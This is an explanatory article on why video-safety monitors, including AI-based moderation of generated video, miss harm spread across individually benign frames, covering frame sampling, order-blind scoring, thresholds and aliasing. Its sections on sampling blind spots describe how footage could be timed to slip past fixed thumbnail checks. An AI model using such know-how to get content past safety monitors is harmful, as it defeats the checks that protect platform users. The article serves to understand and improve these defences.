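# Detecting harm that only appears across a sequence of individually benign video frames

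## What harm across frames is, and how a video monitor works

Video monitors are programs that check footage from security cameras, uploads to online platforms or recordings from robots, and raise an alarm when something looks dangerous or forbidden. Much of what they look for is visible in a single frame, such as a gun, a fire or a person on the wrong side of a fence. Other harm is visible only across several frames. Each event is ordinary on its own, and the harm comes from the order of the events, how often they happen, how long they last, or the absence of an expected next step.

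A shopper lifts an item off a shelf, puts it in a bag and walks past the tills without paying. A still from any of those moments could also show an honest customer. The thefts in PoseLift, a dataset of real-world shoplifting introduced in *Exploring Pose-Based Anomaly Detection for Retail Security* (2025), consist of similarly ordinary steps: someone walks to a shelf, looks it over, reaches, grabs, carries the item off and at some point adjusts their trousers to hide it. Shop staff also rely on the whole sequence. Crime Doctor's *Shoplifting Detention*, a security consultant's guide, tells them to stop someone only if they have continuously watched the person approach the goods, select them, conceal them and fail to pay. Walking past the tills matters because the person is already carrying unpaid goods. Welty's *Shoplifting and Larceny*, an article on North Carolina law, describes a "last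 point of sale rule", under which police and magistrates often infer an intent to steal once someone has carried unpaid goods past the registers.

A robot can also cause harm through actions that each look harmless. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes a household robot that turns on the stove to boil water for dinner, receives a second request, such as fetching a parcel from the porch, and leaves the kitchen. A lit stove and a robot on a porch are both normal, and nothing is wrong at first, but the risk that the pot boils dry or something catches fire grows the longer the robot is away. The paper's safety rule is that the robot must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

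Platforms need monitors because of the volume of video they handle. IT-Online reported that TikTok removed 184,012,576 videos in the first three months of 2026, 178,014,154 of them through automated detection, and later reinstated 8,838,710. The vision models listed in TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) detect objects such as weapons and hate symbols, which a single frame can show. Camera operators need monitors because their attention is limited. The Home Office's *i-LIDS User Guide* (2011), written for a British government programme that tested video analytics, named "operator overload" as the problem to solve. The Home Office has since withdrawn the guide, and it stopped distributing the test footage in November 2014. Robot operators often have nobody watching, but they do have the robot's log.

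### Four ways harm can lie in time

Order is the clearest of them. *SafeMind* (2025), a safety benchmark for robots and other agents controlled by language models, gives the example of opening a pressure cooker before releasing the pressure. Both actions are part of every normal use of the cooker, but doing them in that order is dangerous. The shopper's theft also depends on order. Played backwards, the footage shows a person coming in past the tills, taking an item out of a bag and putting it on the shelf. Order-dependent harm is harm that is present in a clip as filmed but absent when the same frames are in another order.

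Harm can also build up through repetition or duration. *TriNetra* (Bhise, Ahirrao and colleagues, 2026), a surveillance system that combines ordinary and thermal cameras, detects this with explicit counts. It flags loitering when a person has moved less than a hundredth of their own height per frame for at least 150 frames, pacing after two reversals of direction within the last 20 speed measurements, and trespass after 25 frames inside a marked zone. Repeated visits to the same door on different evenings are the same kind of harm spread over days. Flashing video is a more unusual case. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of trustworthiness tests for video models, points out that rapid flashes can trigger epileptic seizures although no static frame shows the danger.

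Only some of these cases, such as pacing, depend on the order of the frames. A man who stands at a door for ten minutes is standing there in every frame, so a monitor could catch him by counting frames, even if they were shuffled.

Harm can also come from omission, when something that should have happened didn't, so no frame records it. *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for checking the safety of such agents, has a rule that an oven, once on, must eventually be turned off, and a stricter version that allows ten minutes. A live monitor with only the looser rule can never raise the alarm, because the oven might still be turned off later. The Home Office included a deadline in its definition of an abandoned bag for the same reason. A bag counts as abandoned if its owner left the area more than sixty seconds ago and has not come back, and the bag is still there. To apply either deadline, a monitor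 has to remember the event that started the countdown and track the time since.

A very brief event is a different kind of problem from all of these. Suppose a hand slips a watch into a pocket in half a second. One frame shows the concealment, but if the monitor does not read that frame, the failure is a sampling miss. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety filters for AI-generated video, separates such clips from ones that are harmful even though every frame passes inspection. The two failures look the same from outside because a harmful clip gets through either way, but they need different fixes. Reading more frames fixes a sampling miss but does not help a monitor that ignores frame order. Real thefts can involve both, because the concealment is quick and its meaning depends on what follows.

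### The parts of a monitor

A monitor is a chain of stages, and each passes on less than it received. What one stage drops, the later ones cannot recover.

Monitoring starts with the camera or the log. If a camera over the shelves doesn't cover the tills, no single recording contains the whole theft. Darkness and glare hide things from ordinary cameras, and saturation or blur spoils thermal images. Bhise and colleagues set out to handle this problem. A robot's equivalent of a recording is its trajectory, the full record of its observations, actions and the resulting states during a task. If the log lists the robot's commands but not whether the stove is on, it may never show that the stove was left burning. Any of the four kinds of harm can go unrecorded at this stage.

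The monitor then samples frames, because large models are too slow and expensive to run on all of them. Yagersew (2026), in *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models*, describes a shop system called Paza. Four cameras at ten frames a second produce about 2,400 frames a minute, and lightweight software detects and tracks people in all of them. It calls a large model, at most ten times a minute, only when someone has lingered for at least three seconds and has also come close to an object, moved a hand towards their torso or apparently picked something up. This arrangement, in which a fast check runs all the time and decides when to call a slower one, is called a cascade. The large model then gets five frames spread evenly over the last five seconds, or roughly one frame a second. Sampling at that interval can miss brief events, and if it misses one step of a sequence,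 the remaining steps can look innocent.

A visual encoder then turns each sampled frame into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar pictures get similar lists. Small differences between pictures, such as the position of a stove knob, may barely change the embedding. Some shop systems reduce each person to a moving skeleton, which protects privacy but leaves out objects such as a chocolate bar in the person's hand. *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection* (2026) reports that some ways of hiding goods are hard to tell from ordinary shopping by pose alone.

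Scoring attaches a number or a verdict to what the encoder produced. Cao and colleagues describe a set-up they take as typical of moderation for generated video, in which a checker gives each of eight sampled frames its own harm score between 0 and 1. Scoring frames one at a time discards order, duration and omission, unless a later stage rebuilds them from something other than the harm scores. The alternative is to score several frames at once with a video language model, which takes video frames and text as input and answers in text. Yagersew's prompt numbers the frames from 1 to 5 and states that an item visible in frame 1 and gone by frame 3 may be a concealed item. This gives the model the frame order, but whether models use it has to be tested.

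The monitor must then combine its scores over time. The simplest rule takes the highest frame score as the clip's score. This rule is order-blind, because rearranging the scored frames doesn't change the result. More elaborate schemes can have the same weakness at an earlier step. *Efficient Zero-Shot Video Anomaly Detection via Signal-Aware Adaptive Fusion (SAAF)* (2026) gives the example of a person lying motionless on a walkway. The frame scores 0.78, which is above the 0.4 threshold for running a second check on the whole video. That check returns 0.85, and the weighted total is 0.4 × 0.78 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.822. This works well for a collapsed pedestrian, who looks alarming in a single frame. But the shopper's frames might all score 0.1, in which case the check that could have found the theft never runs.

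Memory is the other weak point of this stage. Paza keeps five seconds of frames per person, which is enough to show someone hiding an item. That person may not walk past the tills until ten minutes later, so Paza can flag the concealment but not the failure to pay. The system built by Bhise and colleagues attaches its counts to a track, the software's record of one person's path, and deletes the track after 30 frames without a match. Someone who stays behind a pillar for longer would presumably be tracked as a new person, with the loitering count back at zero. Their tests on real images could hardly have exposed this, because the longest sequence they assembled had 42 frames and the loitering flag needs 150.

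A threshold converts the score into a decision. Cao and colleagues used a common approach, setting the threshold so that a fixed share of benign clips would exceed it. Weak evidence is the most likely to be missed. Four visits to a back door might score 0.3 each against a threshold of 0.5, and if the monitor compares them one at a time, it flags nothing, just as it would after a single visit.

Detection delay is the time between the point at which harm could first be recognised and the alarm. A simple rule that checks for a missed deadline leaves no time to prevent the violation, because ten minutes after the robot left the kitchen, the rule is already broken. Wang and Wei therefore have their monitor estimate the probability that the robot will stay within the rule, and step in when that probability drops too low.

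The last stage is human review, where the form of the evidence matters a great deal. Cao and colleagues showed 110 people generated clips that a frame-by-frame checker had passed and an AI judge had found harmful. Each participant saw the clips in only one form. People blocked 70.6% of the clips when shown as ordinary video, 59.8% when shown as eight stills, and only 9.8% when shown as a single frame. They blocked about 5% of benign clips in each form. A guard who received an alert as one snapshot would therefore lack most of the information needed to judge it. Paza saves four seconds before the event and three after it, which is much better for judging a concealment but too short to include the tills. TikTok has a tool that points moderators to suspect items in video frames so that they can review the video in context. This should help with weapons, but the tool has nothing to point to when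 the harm involves no suspect item.

### Precision, recall, false-positive rate and AUC

Yagersew tested the language-model part of Paza on 169 staged clips, 86 of shoplifting and 83 of normal shopping. The model flagged 51 of the shoplifting clips and 6 of the normal ones.

Recall, the share of harmful items that the monitor catches, was 59.3% (51 of 86). Precision, the share of alarms that are right, was 89.5% (51 of 57). The false-positive rate, the share of benign items that set off an alarm, was 7.2% (6 of 83). Yagersew plausibly blames the missed thefts on sampling, because the concealment fell between the five frames, and quotes a description in which the items stay on the table throughout. Yagersew expects substantially higher recall in a live shop, where a suspicious movement triggers the check, but had not yet measured it.

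The precision figure depends on how common theft is, and about half of these clips were thefts. Suppose instead that one shopper in a thousand steals, and the model checks 100,000 shoppers with the same recall and false-positive rate. It would catch about 59 of the 100 thieves and accuse about 7,200 honest customers, so its precision would be below 1%. Paza's first check would spare many of those customers, though how many is unknown. Recall and the false-positive rate depend much less on the mix of cases than precision does.

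The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on the monitor's job. The Home Office used the formula (1 + α) × recall × precision ÷ (recall + α × precision), in which a larger weight α makes recall count for more. For abandoned bags, it set α at 0.35 when a guard had to respond to each alarm at once, and at 35 when the system only chose what to record for later study. Yagersew's figures would give a score of 0.79 with α at 0.35 and 0.60 with α at 35.

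All these numbers change with the threshold, but AUC does not. It is the probability that a randomly drawn harmful item scores above a randomly drawn benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. If three harmful clips score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two benign clips score 0.5 and 0.2, the harmful clip scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The same monitor would still miss all three harmful clips if its threshold were set at 0.95.

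## Why checking frames one by one misses harm in their order

A common way to moderate a video is to run an image checker on individual frames. Mux, a video-hosting company, describes a typical version in its customer guide *Moderate a video*. By default, the software takes one thumbnail every ten seconds, scores each from 0 to 1 for violence and separately for sexual content, and keeps the highest score of each kind. It flags the video if the highest score is above 0.8 for violence or above 0.7 for sexual content.

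Moderation API's *Analyze videos* describes the same rule, under which one flagged frame flags the whole video. By default, the service checks at most ten frames, even from a ten-minute video. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, reports that some customers build their own version by sampling, for example, two frames a second and sending each one to AWS's image-moderation service. The method is appealing because it is cheap and lets a company use its existing photo-checking software on video straight away.

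In symbols, suppose a clip V has T frames, f₁ to f_T, and the checker gives frame f a harm score s(f). Dense checking gives the clip the score

b(V) = max { s(f₁), s(f₂), …, s(f_T) }

and blocks the clip if b(V) is above a threshold τ. A sampled checker takes the same maximum over only the frames it reads.

### Why reordering the frames changes nothing

Shuffling a clip keeps the same frames, and therefore the same set of scores, so their maximum b(V) stays the same.

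The same is true of many checkers that score a whole clip at once. Such a checker turns each frame into an embedding ψ(f), pools the embeddings by adding or averaging them, and computes a score Φ from the result:

g(V) = Φ( ψ(f₁) + ψ(f₂) + … + ψ(f_T) )

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so Φ gets the same input before and after the shuffle and returns the same score. A larger or better-trained Φ wouldn't help, because summing has already removed the order. The same happens with any symmetric pooling, which means any way of combining embeddings that ignores their order. *Deep Sets* (2017) uses networks of this form on purpose, for problems where the input is a set and its order shouldn't matter.

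Cao and colleagues, who give both proofs, point out that an order-blind monitor gives a clip with order-dependent harm the same score as a harmless shuffle of that clip, so no threshold can block the harmful version and pass the harmless one.

The proofs don't cover a checker that samples frames, because shuffling the clip can change its result by accident. If only frame 35 is unsafe and the checker reads frames 28 and 42, the clip passes, but a shuffle might move the unsafe frame into position 42. Checking every frame fixes this sampling error. The proofs also don't apply to a network that receives each frame's position along with its content. A monitor that encodes each frame separately but keeps the embeddings in sequence still has the order, and loses it only if it pools them symmetrically.

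### The bag and the shelf

This argument has a practical gap, because cameras don't record events with their frames shuffled. A shop monitor that can't tell a theft from a shuffled version of it works no worse on real footage. Ignoring order matters only when a real, harmless event has nearly the same frames as a harmful one.

Shops do have such events. The real thefts in *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection*, which come from two years of one American store's surveillance records, include people putting goods into a bag that they are holding or have set on the floor. The harmless opposite is a customer who has been carrying goods in a bag, changes their mind and puts something back. Here are some invented scores for the four frames that both events share:

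| Frame | What it shows | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Item on the shelf, hand next to it | 0.05 |
| B | Item in the hand, between shelf and bag | 0.10 |
| C | Item half inside the bag | 0.35 |
| D | Bag closed, hand empty | 0.10 |

Suppose a checker scores each frame of a four-frame clip separately for harm. In the order A, B, C, D, the frames show someone hiding an item, and in the order D, C, B, A, they show someone returning it. Both clips contain the same frames, so both have a highest score of 0.35 and an average of 0.15, and no threshold on either number can block one clip and pass the other. For example, a threshold of 0.5 on the highest score passes both clips, and a threshold of 0.3 blocks both.

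Real clips of the two events would not be exact mirror images, so their scores would differ a little, but the theft would not necessarily score higher. If the returned item happened to be more visible at the mouth of the bag, the return might score 0.37 and the theft 0.35. A threshold of 0.36 would then flag the return and miss the theft.

Lowering the threshold to 0.3 does catch the thief, but it also flags many innocent customers. Suppose that in one week a camera records 10 concealments, 40 returns, and 150 customers taking a phone or purse out of their own bag beside a shelf, and that the highest score in every clip falls between 0.3 and 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags nobody. At 0.3, it flags all 10 thieves and 190 innocent people, so its precision is 5%. Mux suggests thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 to customers who want strict moderation, and warns that even mildly suggestive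 or mildly violent content will then set off the flag. Accepting those extra flags is reasonable when the frames contain something borderline, but not when the frames of a harmful event look like those of an ordinary one.

*Retro-Actions* (2019) offers some evidence that natural opposites, such as opening and closing a jar, consist of nearly the same frames in a different order. It notes that frames of the two actions are indistinguishable without their order, and it plays videos of one action backwards to create training examples of the other. On a dataset of 27 hand gestures, a model learned seven of the gestures without any real examples of them and reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 94.9% with full training data. Reversed footage of one action was evidently a decent substitute for real footage of the other.

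Bagad and Zisserman (2025), in *Chirality in Action*, tested how pooling affects a classifier's ability to distinguish opposite actions in naturally filmed videos. They took pairs such as opening and closing a door, or picking up and putting down a laptop, from three existing datasets. They encoded up to 16 frames per video separately with CLIP, a widely used image model, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two actions in each pair apart, a task where chance accuracy is 50%. When they averaged the frame embeddings, accuracy was 53.5% on short clips of people handling objects, 63.4% on kitchen videos and 54.7% on videos of household activities. When they joined the same embeddings in order instead, accuracy rose to 71.6%, 71.6% and 67.7%. The encoder was the same each time, so the gain came from keeping the frame order, which averaging discards.

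Averaging still beat chance, and by 13 points in the kitchens, so the clips must have differed in more than frame order, perhaps in how a hand grips an object or how long each stage lasts. A shop monitor that ignores order might also pick up such clues, but they would be weak and might not work in a different shop.

The closest real data to the bag and shelf example comes from inside cars. In *Order Matters*, Ponbagavathi and Roitberg (2025) compared a standard way of pooling frames without position information with their own method, which adds a code for each frame's position. Standard pooling recognised 51% of the clips of someone fetching an object and mistook 37% of them for placing one. With the position codes, these figures changed to 83% and 8%. Recognition of placing an object rose from 62% to 80%.

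The results for bags were much weaker. Standard pooling recognised 14% of the clips of someone putting a laptop into a bag, and the new method recognised none. Both recognised 43% of the clips of someone taking a laptop out. These percentages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests very few test clips, so I wouldn't read much into the drop. The new method mostly labelled putting a laptop into a bag as placing an object, which is close to correct. But a monitor that uses the order of frames must also identify the object going into the bag.

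### How much harmful video gets through

Cao and colleagues measured how often a frame checker passes clips with this kind of harm. They took their prompts from *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for AI video generators. One of its categories, sequential action risk, covers actions that look harmless frame by frame but not as a whole. Cao and colleagues used 52 targets from this category and rendered each one four times with LTX-Video, an open video generator. Each clip had 97 frames and lasted about four seconds.

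The image classifier Q16 then scored eight evenly spaced frames from each clip and passed the clip if no frame scored above 0.45. Separately, a small video language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, processed eight frames in order and classified the clip as a whole as harmful or not. A clip counted as missed if Q16 passed it but Qwen2.5-VL-7B classified it as harmful. With the benchmark's own wording as the prompt, Q16 missed 26 of 208 clips, and 17 of the 52 targets had at least one missed clip.

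Across all the prompt wordings the researchers tried, the checker had missed 107 clips. It could have missed them because it skipped the harmful frames or because no single frame looked harmful to it, so the researchers scored all 97 frames of each clip, twelve times as many as before. This caught 35 of the clips, about a third, which had been missed because of the frames skipped earlier. In the other 72, every frame passed.

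The frames all passed Q16, but a better image checker might have flagged some of them. When the researchers showed Qwen2.5-VL 29 saved clips of the second kind one frame at a time, it flagged 24.1% of the clips. Today's best models are far stronger, but there may be little more to find in single frames. People who saw a single frame blocked it 5.4% of the time when it came from these clips and 4.6% of the time when it came from benign clips.

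The researchers set the threshold so that 5% of benign clips would exceed it, but they had only 30 benign clips to set it on. When they resampled those clips at random many times, the threshold ranged from 0.28, where 26.9% of targets produced a missed clip, to 0.88, where 61.5% did. The exact miss rate is therefore unreliable, but a stricter threshold would help little. Lowering it from 0.45 to 0.28 reduced the number of targets with a missed clip only from 17 to 14. In three of the missed clips, the highest frame scores were between 0.02 and 0.28, so a threshold would have to be close to zero to catch all three.

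A checker that scores the whole clip can still miss the order of its frames. Cao and colleagues tested X-CLIP, which measures how well a video matches a piece of text. They took 168 real clips of people doing energetic things, shuffled each one eight times, and compared the scores. The average match was 0.2429 in order and 0.2430 shuffled, and the AUC for telling clips from their shuffles was 0.499, which is about chance. X-CLIP isn't exactly symmetric, so the proofs don't cover it, but in this test it behaved as though they did. However, a single frame often shows which sport someone is playing, so a model can match many clips to their descriptions without using order. Pairs of opposite actions would have been a harder and more relevant test. A later section covers whether video language models do better.

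The researchers also built an order-aware detector, which separated the missed clips from their own shuffles with an AUC of 0.74. A frame checker scores 0.5 on this task because shuffling doesn't change the frames. So order carries a usable signal, but the result is limited evidence that the detector would work in practice. The same model had originally judged the clips harmful, so the test partly measured its agreement with itself. The test also relied on shuffled clips, which a real monitor won't encounter, and the researchers didn't measure how many benign videos the detector would block. Its AUC fell to 0.52 on prompts designed to defeat it.

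### What people could see, and where the fault lies

In the human study, 110 participants rated 61 missed clips and 64 benign ones, and a rating above 50 out of 100 counted as a decision to block. The AI judge helped choose the clips but didn't score them. Besides the ordinary videos, stills and single frames, the study included shuffled and reversed videos to test directly whether order matters.

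| Form shown | Missed clips blocked | Benign clips blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Video in order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight stills | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| Single frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

I think the reversed videos are the study's best evidence that the harm depended on the direction of events. People blocked them even less often than the shuffled videos, which they might have passed because they couldn't tell what was going on. That explanation fits the reversed videos less well, since they play smoothly, with every frame next to its original neighbours. Reversal is also the change that matters in the bag and shelf example.

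People scored about 11 percentage points lower with eight stills than with the full video, and another 50 points lower with only one frame. The AI judge read the same eight stills, and the frame checker also read eight frames, evenly spaced through the clip. For these clips, then, the sampling kept most of the evidence, and the checker lost it by scoring each frame alone. A provider could recover much of it without reading more frames, by giving the same eight to a model that considers them together and in order.

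The judge had picked the clips by reading eight stills from each, so any clip whose harm was visible only in the full motion had little chance of getting into the study. The 59.8% therefore probably makes eight stills look more effective than they are. The clips were also only four seconds long, so the stills were about half a second apart. Sampling one frame every ten seconds would capture far less of the evidence.

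The wording of the question may also have lowered the single-frame figure. Participants read the same description of the harm as the AI judge. For sequential actions, it specified something unsafe that emerges only from the sequence of frames, so someone looking at a single frame might reasonably answer that it shows no such thing. This matters less for the reversed videos, which do show a sequence.

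People were also much better than the judge at noticing when the frames were out of order. The judge still called 54% of the shuffled clips harmful, while a majority of human raters did so for only 11%. Human ratings separated clips from their shuffles with an AUC of 0.84, compared with the detector's 0.74, so there is room for a better detector.

### Where order has to enter, and what the tests leave out

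In a follow-up, *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied video that viewers watch while an AI system is still generating it. They counted the harmful frames that reached the viewer before a monitor intervened. In 36 streams that went straight into a harmful sequence of actions, viewers saw an average of 15.69 harmful frames when there was no monitor. An image checker running on every frame reduced this to 6.58. A video language model that checked each chunk of about twelve frames as a clip reduced it to 0.86.

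The image checker did worse than the video model but was still useful, so some of the harm in these "sequential" streams must have been visible in single frames. The comparison also favours the video model, because that model helped label which frames were harmful and because the image checker inspected each chunk only after viewers had seen it. Across all types of harm, holding chunks back until the image checker had finished improved its result from 9.36 harmful frames to 7.27.

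The follow-up also found a case where sensitivity to frame order didn't help. To avoid running the video model on everything, the researchers trained a first stage that uses less compute to choose which chunks the model should process. Versions of this stage trained to be sensitive to order let through 3.17 to 4.36 harmful frames, compared with 2.22 to 3.62 for order-blind versions, though the researchers had expected order to help. A chunk lasts only three quarters of a second, which is probably too short for order to matter much. An order-blind first stage can therefore work well if it only has to flag chunks for a closer look. In the shop, it could flag everyone who moves an item between a bag and a shelf, and a second model could work out which way the item went.

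All of these harmful clips came from video generators, and most of the evidence concerns LTX-Video. When Cao and colleagues tried four other generators in the first study, between 29% and 46% of the sequential-action targets they tested led to a missed clip, so the problem isn't limited to one generator. But a four-second clip made to show one action is much simpler than an afternoon of shop footage. The researchers also tested a typical moderation system that they rebuilt from open components, not a live service.

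The largest omission is harm that depends on context. The first study included 71 targets of this type, in which harmless elements become harmful when a viewer links them over time. Miao and colleagues give the example of a billboard that shows the first half of a swear word and then the second. With the benchmark's own wording, none of these targets produced a missed clip. This more likely reflects the generators' limits than the frame checkers' accuracy. Miao and colleagues found that weaker generators can appear safer because they fail to depict abstract risks such as these, which leaves the checker no harmful clip to miss. Shoplifting also depends on context, since putting an item in a bag is only theft if the person doesn't pay for it, and these experiments provide almost no evidence of how often monitors miss harm of that sort.

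## What frame sampling leaves out

Skipped frames accounted for about a third of the misses in Cao and colleagues' study, where the checker read a frame roughly every half second. Many monitors leave much longer gaps between frames.

The usual method is uniform sampling, which means reading frames at equal intervals. A designer can fix either the sampling rate, such as one frame a second, or the total number of frames, such as 64. With a fixed total, longer videos have wider gaps between sampled frames. Many systems sample at a fixed rate up to a maximum number of frames and widen the interval for videos that would exceed it.

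### What the main services read, and why they ration frames

Google's Gemini models read one frame a second by default. Google's developer guide, *Video understanding*, warns that fast action may lose detail at this rate. Customers can choose another rate, up to 24 frames a second. Alibaba Cloud's *Image and video understanding* gives a default of two frames a second for Qwen models, with a permitted range of 0.1 to 10. If that produces more frames than a set maximum, the software keeps an evenly spaced subset.

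Amazon's Nova 2 Lite samples one frame a second from videos of up to 16 minutes. For longer videos, AWS's *Multimodal understanding* gives a fixed total of 960 frames, which would put the frames of an hour-long video 3.75 seconds apart. A table in the same guide contradicts this, listing 1,200 frames for a 20-minute video, so a customer would have to test which is right. AWS advises keeping videos with a lot of motion under 16 minutes.

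Some leading models don't accept video at all. OpenAI's product page *GPT-6 Astra* lists text and images as the model's only inputs, so a developer who builds a monitor on it has to extract frames and send them as images. Anthropic's *Vision* also describes image input for Claude models. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra takes up to 500 images per request on the data platform Databricks, according to the platform's *query vision models*. If 500 frames are spread evenly over an hour of footage, they are 7.2 seconds apart.

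These limits exist because a model converts each frame into tokens, the units of input that it processes and that customers pay for. Google counts 66 tokens for a low-resolution frame and 258 for a high-resolution one. At one low-resolution frame a second, a model that accepts a million tokens can process a three-hour video. At 24 frames a second, the frames alone would reach that limit in about ten and a half minutes. A designer can lower the resolution to include more frames, since four low-resolution frames use about as many tokens as one high-resolution frame, but a small item such as a watch may then be too blurred to identify.

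Processing video from a camera that runs continuously is expensive. AWS's estimates work out to 288 tokens per frame, so one camera read at one frame a second produces about 25 million tokens a day. At $10 per million, OpenAI's standard input price for GPT-6 Astra, that would cost about $250 a day. Reading 25 frames a second would cost more than $6,000 a day. These figures combine one company's token count with another's price, and cheaper models exist, but few shops could afford anything close to these amounts.

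### The chance of catching an event

Suppose a monitor reads a frame every D seconds, and an event lasts d seconds and is equally likely to begin at any point between two frames. Let U be the wait from the start of the event to the next frame, which is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to D. The monitor gets at least one frame of the event if U is no longer than d. The following frame comes D seconds later, so the monitor gets at least two if U + D is no longer than d. Therefore:

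P(at least one frame) = min(1, d/D)

P(at least two frames) = 0 if d is at most D, d/D − 1 if d is between D and 2D, and 1 if d is at least 2D

A single frame can show a gun, but at least two are needed to tell which direction it is moving. A monitor that samples one frame a second has a 50% chance of getting one frame of a concealment that lasts half a second, and no chance of getting two. It would have to sample four frames a second to be certain of getting two. In general, the sampling interval must be no longer than half the duration of the shortest event whose direction matters.

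Here is what the formulas give for several settings:

| Setting | Interval | Chance of a frame of a one-second event | Shortest event certain to get two frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 0.5 s | 100% | 1 s |
| Gemini's default | 1 s | 100% | 2 s |
| 960 frames from one hour | 3.75 s | 26.7% | 7.5 s |
| 500 frames from one hour | 7.2 s | 13.9% | 14.4 s |
| 64 frames from ten minutes | 9.4 s | 10.7% | 18.8 s |
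| 10 frames from ten minutes | 60 s | 1.7% | 2 min |

Harm that consists of several brief steps is much easier to miss. Suppose the ten-minute video read in 64 frames shows a theft with two telling steps of one second each. If the second step starts a whole number of sampling intervals after the first, any set of frames that catches one step catches both, and the chance of catching both is 10.7%. But for 79% of possible lags, no starting point for the sampling would catch both. Averaged over all lags, the chance is 10.7% of 10.7%, or about 1.1%.

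These figures apply to evidence that disappears when the event ends, but a lot of evidence lasts longer. A stove stays lit, so a frame every ten seconds is enough to check whether a robot has left it on for ten minutes. The same sampling rate would show that an item had gone from a shelf, but not whether it went into a basket or a pocket, the detail that matters in a theft.

### Permanent blind spots and random offsets

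The formulas assume that sampling starts at a random point. A sampler that always starts at the first frame checks the same frames every time, so rechecking an uploaded video won't catch an event that the first check missed. Someone who knew that a platform used Mux's default settings could fit nine seconds of forbidden footage between two thumbnails.

Starting each check at a new random offset removes the blind spots, so an uploader can no longer find a safe place to hide an event. A one-second event anywhere in the ten-minute video has a 10.7% chance of being sampled in each check and a 68% chance of being sampled at least once in ten checks. Random offsets don't make sampling more efficient, though. Ten checks read 640 frames, and a single pass with 640 evenly spaced frames would be certain to include the event.

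A random starting point still leaves the frames equally spaced, so it doesn't help catch two steps whose lag isn't close to a multiple of the sampling interval. The sampler can instead divide the video into equal intervals and pick a random moment within each one. The chance of catching both steps is then about 1.1% for almost any lag longer than about one interval, whereas with equally spaced frames it is 10.7% for a few lags and zero for most. But neighbouring frames can be almost two intervals apart, so an event has to last twice as long to guarantee that the monitor catches it.

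### Repeated motion

Equal spacing can also misrepresent repeated motion, an effect called aliasing. It is the reason that wheels sometimes seem to turn backwards in films.

A monitor that samples 64 frames from a ten-minute video reads one every 9.375 seconds. If a man in the video circles a parked car once every ten seconds, each frame shows him a sixteenth of a lap behind his position in the previous one. He appears to walk slowly backwards, completing four laps in ten minutes, when he has actually gone round the car 60 times. If the frames were exactly ten seconds apart, he would appear to stand still.

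To follow a steady cycle, a monitor needs more than two frames per cycle. At one frame a second, for example, a video that flashes exactly five times a second would look constant. Aliasing could also make a thief appear to be putting items back. If the thief moves items from shelf to bag at a regular pace and the sampling interval is slightly shorter than each trip, the frames show the stages of the trip in reverse. A monitor is more likely to miscount the trips than to see this reversal, which is unlikely because a real thief's pace would vary and the shelf would visibly empty. Picking a random moment within each interval breaks up the false pattern but doesn't restore the true count.

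### What models do with more frames

Reading more frames solves the arithmetic problem, but the model still has to use them. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Moment-Video* with 1,000 short videos, each with a question about a brief event, such as how many times a volleyball player hit the ball or which button someone clicked on a screen. They revised or removed questions that a viewer could answer from the scenes before and after the event. They also timed 609 events that viewers needed to see to answer a sample of 300 questions. The median event lasted 0.54 seconds, and 88% lasted a second or less.

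The best of 34 models, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 39.6% of the questions correctly, while people answered 84.3% correctly on a sample of 200. That gap is very large, though the comparison is slightly unfair to the models. About a quarter of the questions were multiple choice, and a model got credit for these only if it picked the right option in every ordering. The test also didn't include OpenAI's GPT-6 models or any Claude model.

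Most of the models read one frame a second in the main test. At that rate, an event of median length has a 54% chance of appearing in one frame and can't appear in two. At five frames a second, it always appears in at least two. Gemini-3.1-Pro improved from 26.9% at one frame a second to 38.3% at five, but scored 36.3% at eight and 36.6% at sixteen. Gemini-3-Flash followed a similar pattern. These results roughly fit this arithmetic if missing frames limited the models at first and something else limited them afterwards.

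Other models gained much less. Qwen3.5-27B rose only from 24.1% at one frame a second to 25.7% at sixteen, even though its frame limit also increased from 64 to 128. On videos short enough that the limit didn't matter, GPT-5.4 rose from 17.1% to 31.8% when the rate increased from one frame a second to eight, but InternVL3.5-30B-A3B, an open model, fell from 21.5% to 19.0%.

A frame taken during an event doesn't always show what happened, so two reviewers inspected the frames that five models had received for the 300 sampled questions. At one frame per second, the frames clearly showed 42% to 44% of the necessary events, and at eight frames per second, they showed 90% to 97%. The number of questions with sufficient evidence rose from fewer than 70 to between 253 and 291, depending on the model. But sampling was no longer the main problem at the higher rate, because even on the questions with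 sufficient evidence, the four open models were right only 21% to 32% of the time, and GPT-5.4 was right 36% of the time.

In the same review, sampling at one frame a second left each model with no evidence for well over a hundred of the questions, yet the five models still answered 20.5% to 23.9% of them correctly. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for questions with sufficient evidence, because the questions are different. But some correct answers clearly came from guesses based on the rest of the scene. A video monitor could likewise flag the right clip without having received any frames of the harmful event.

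The models did make some use of the frames they received. When Liu and colleagues removed the frames showing the necessary events, the accuracy of three open models fell by 7.7 to 15 percentage points. Shuffling the frames without removing any lowered it by 2.4 to 7.9 points. The effect of shuffling depended heavily on the type of question. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell from 21.4% to 11.0% on counting questions but stayed about the same on questions about whether something happened, at 28.9% in order and 29.6% shuffled. A shuffle test with only the second type of question would have suggested that the model does not use frame order.

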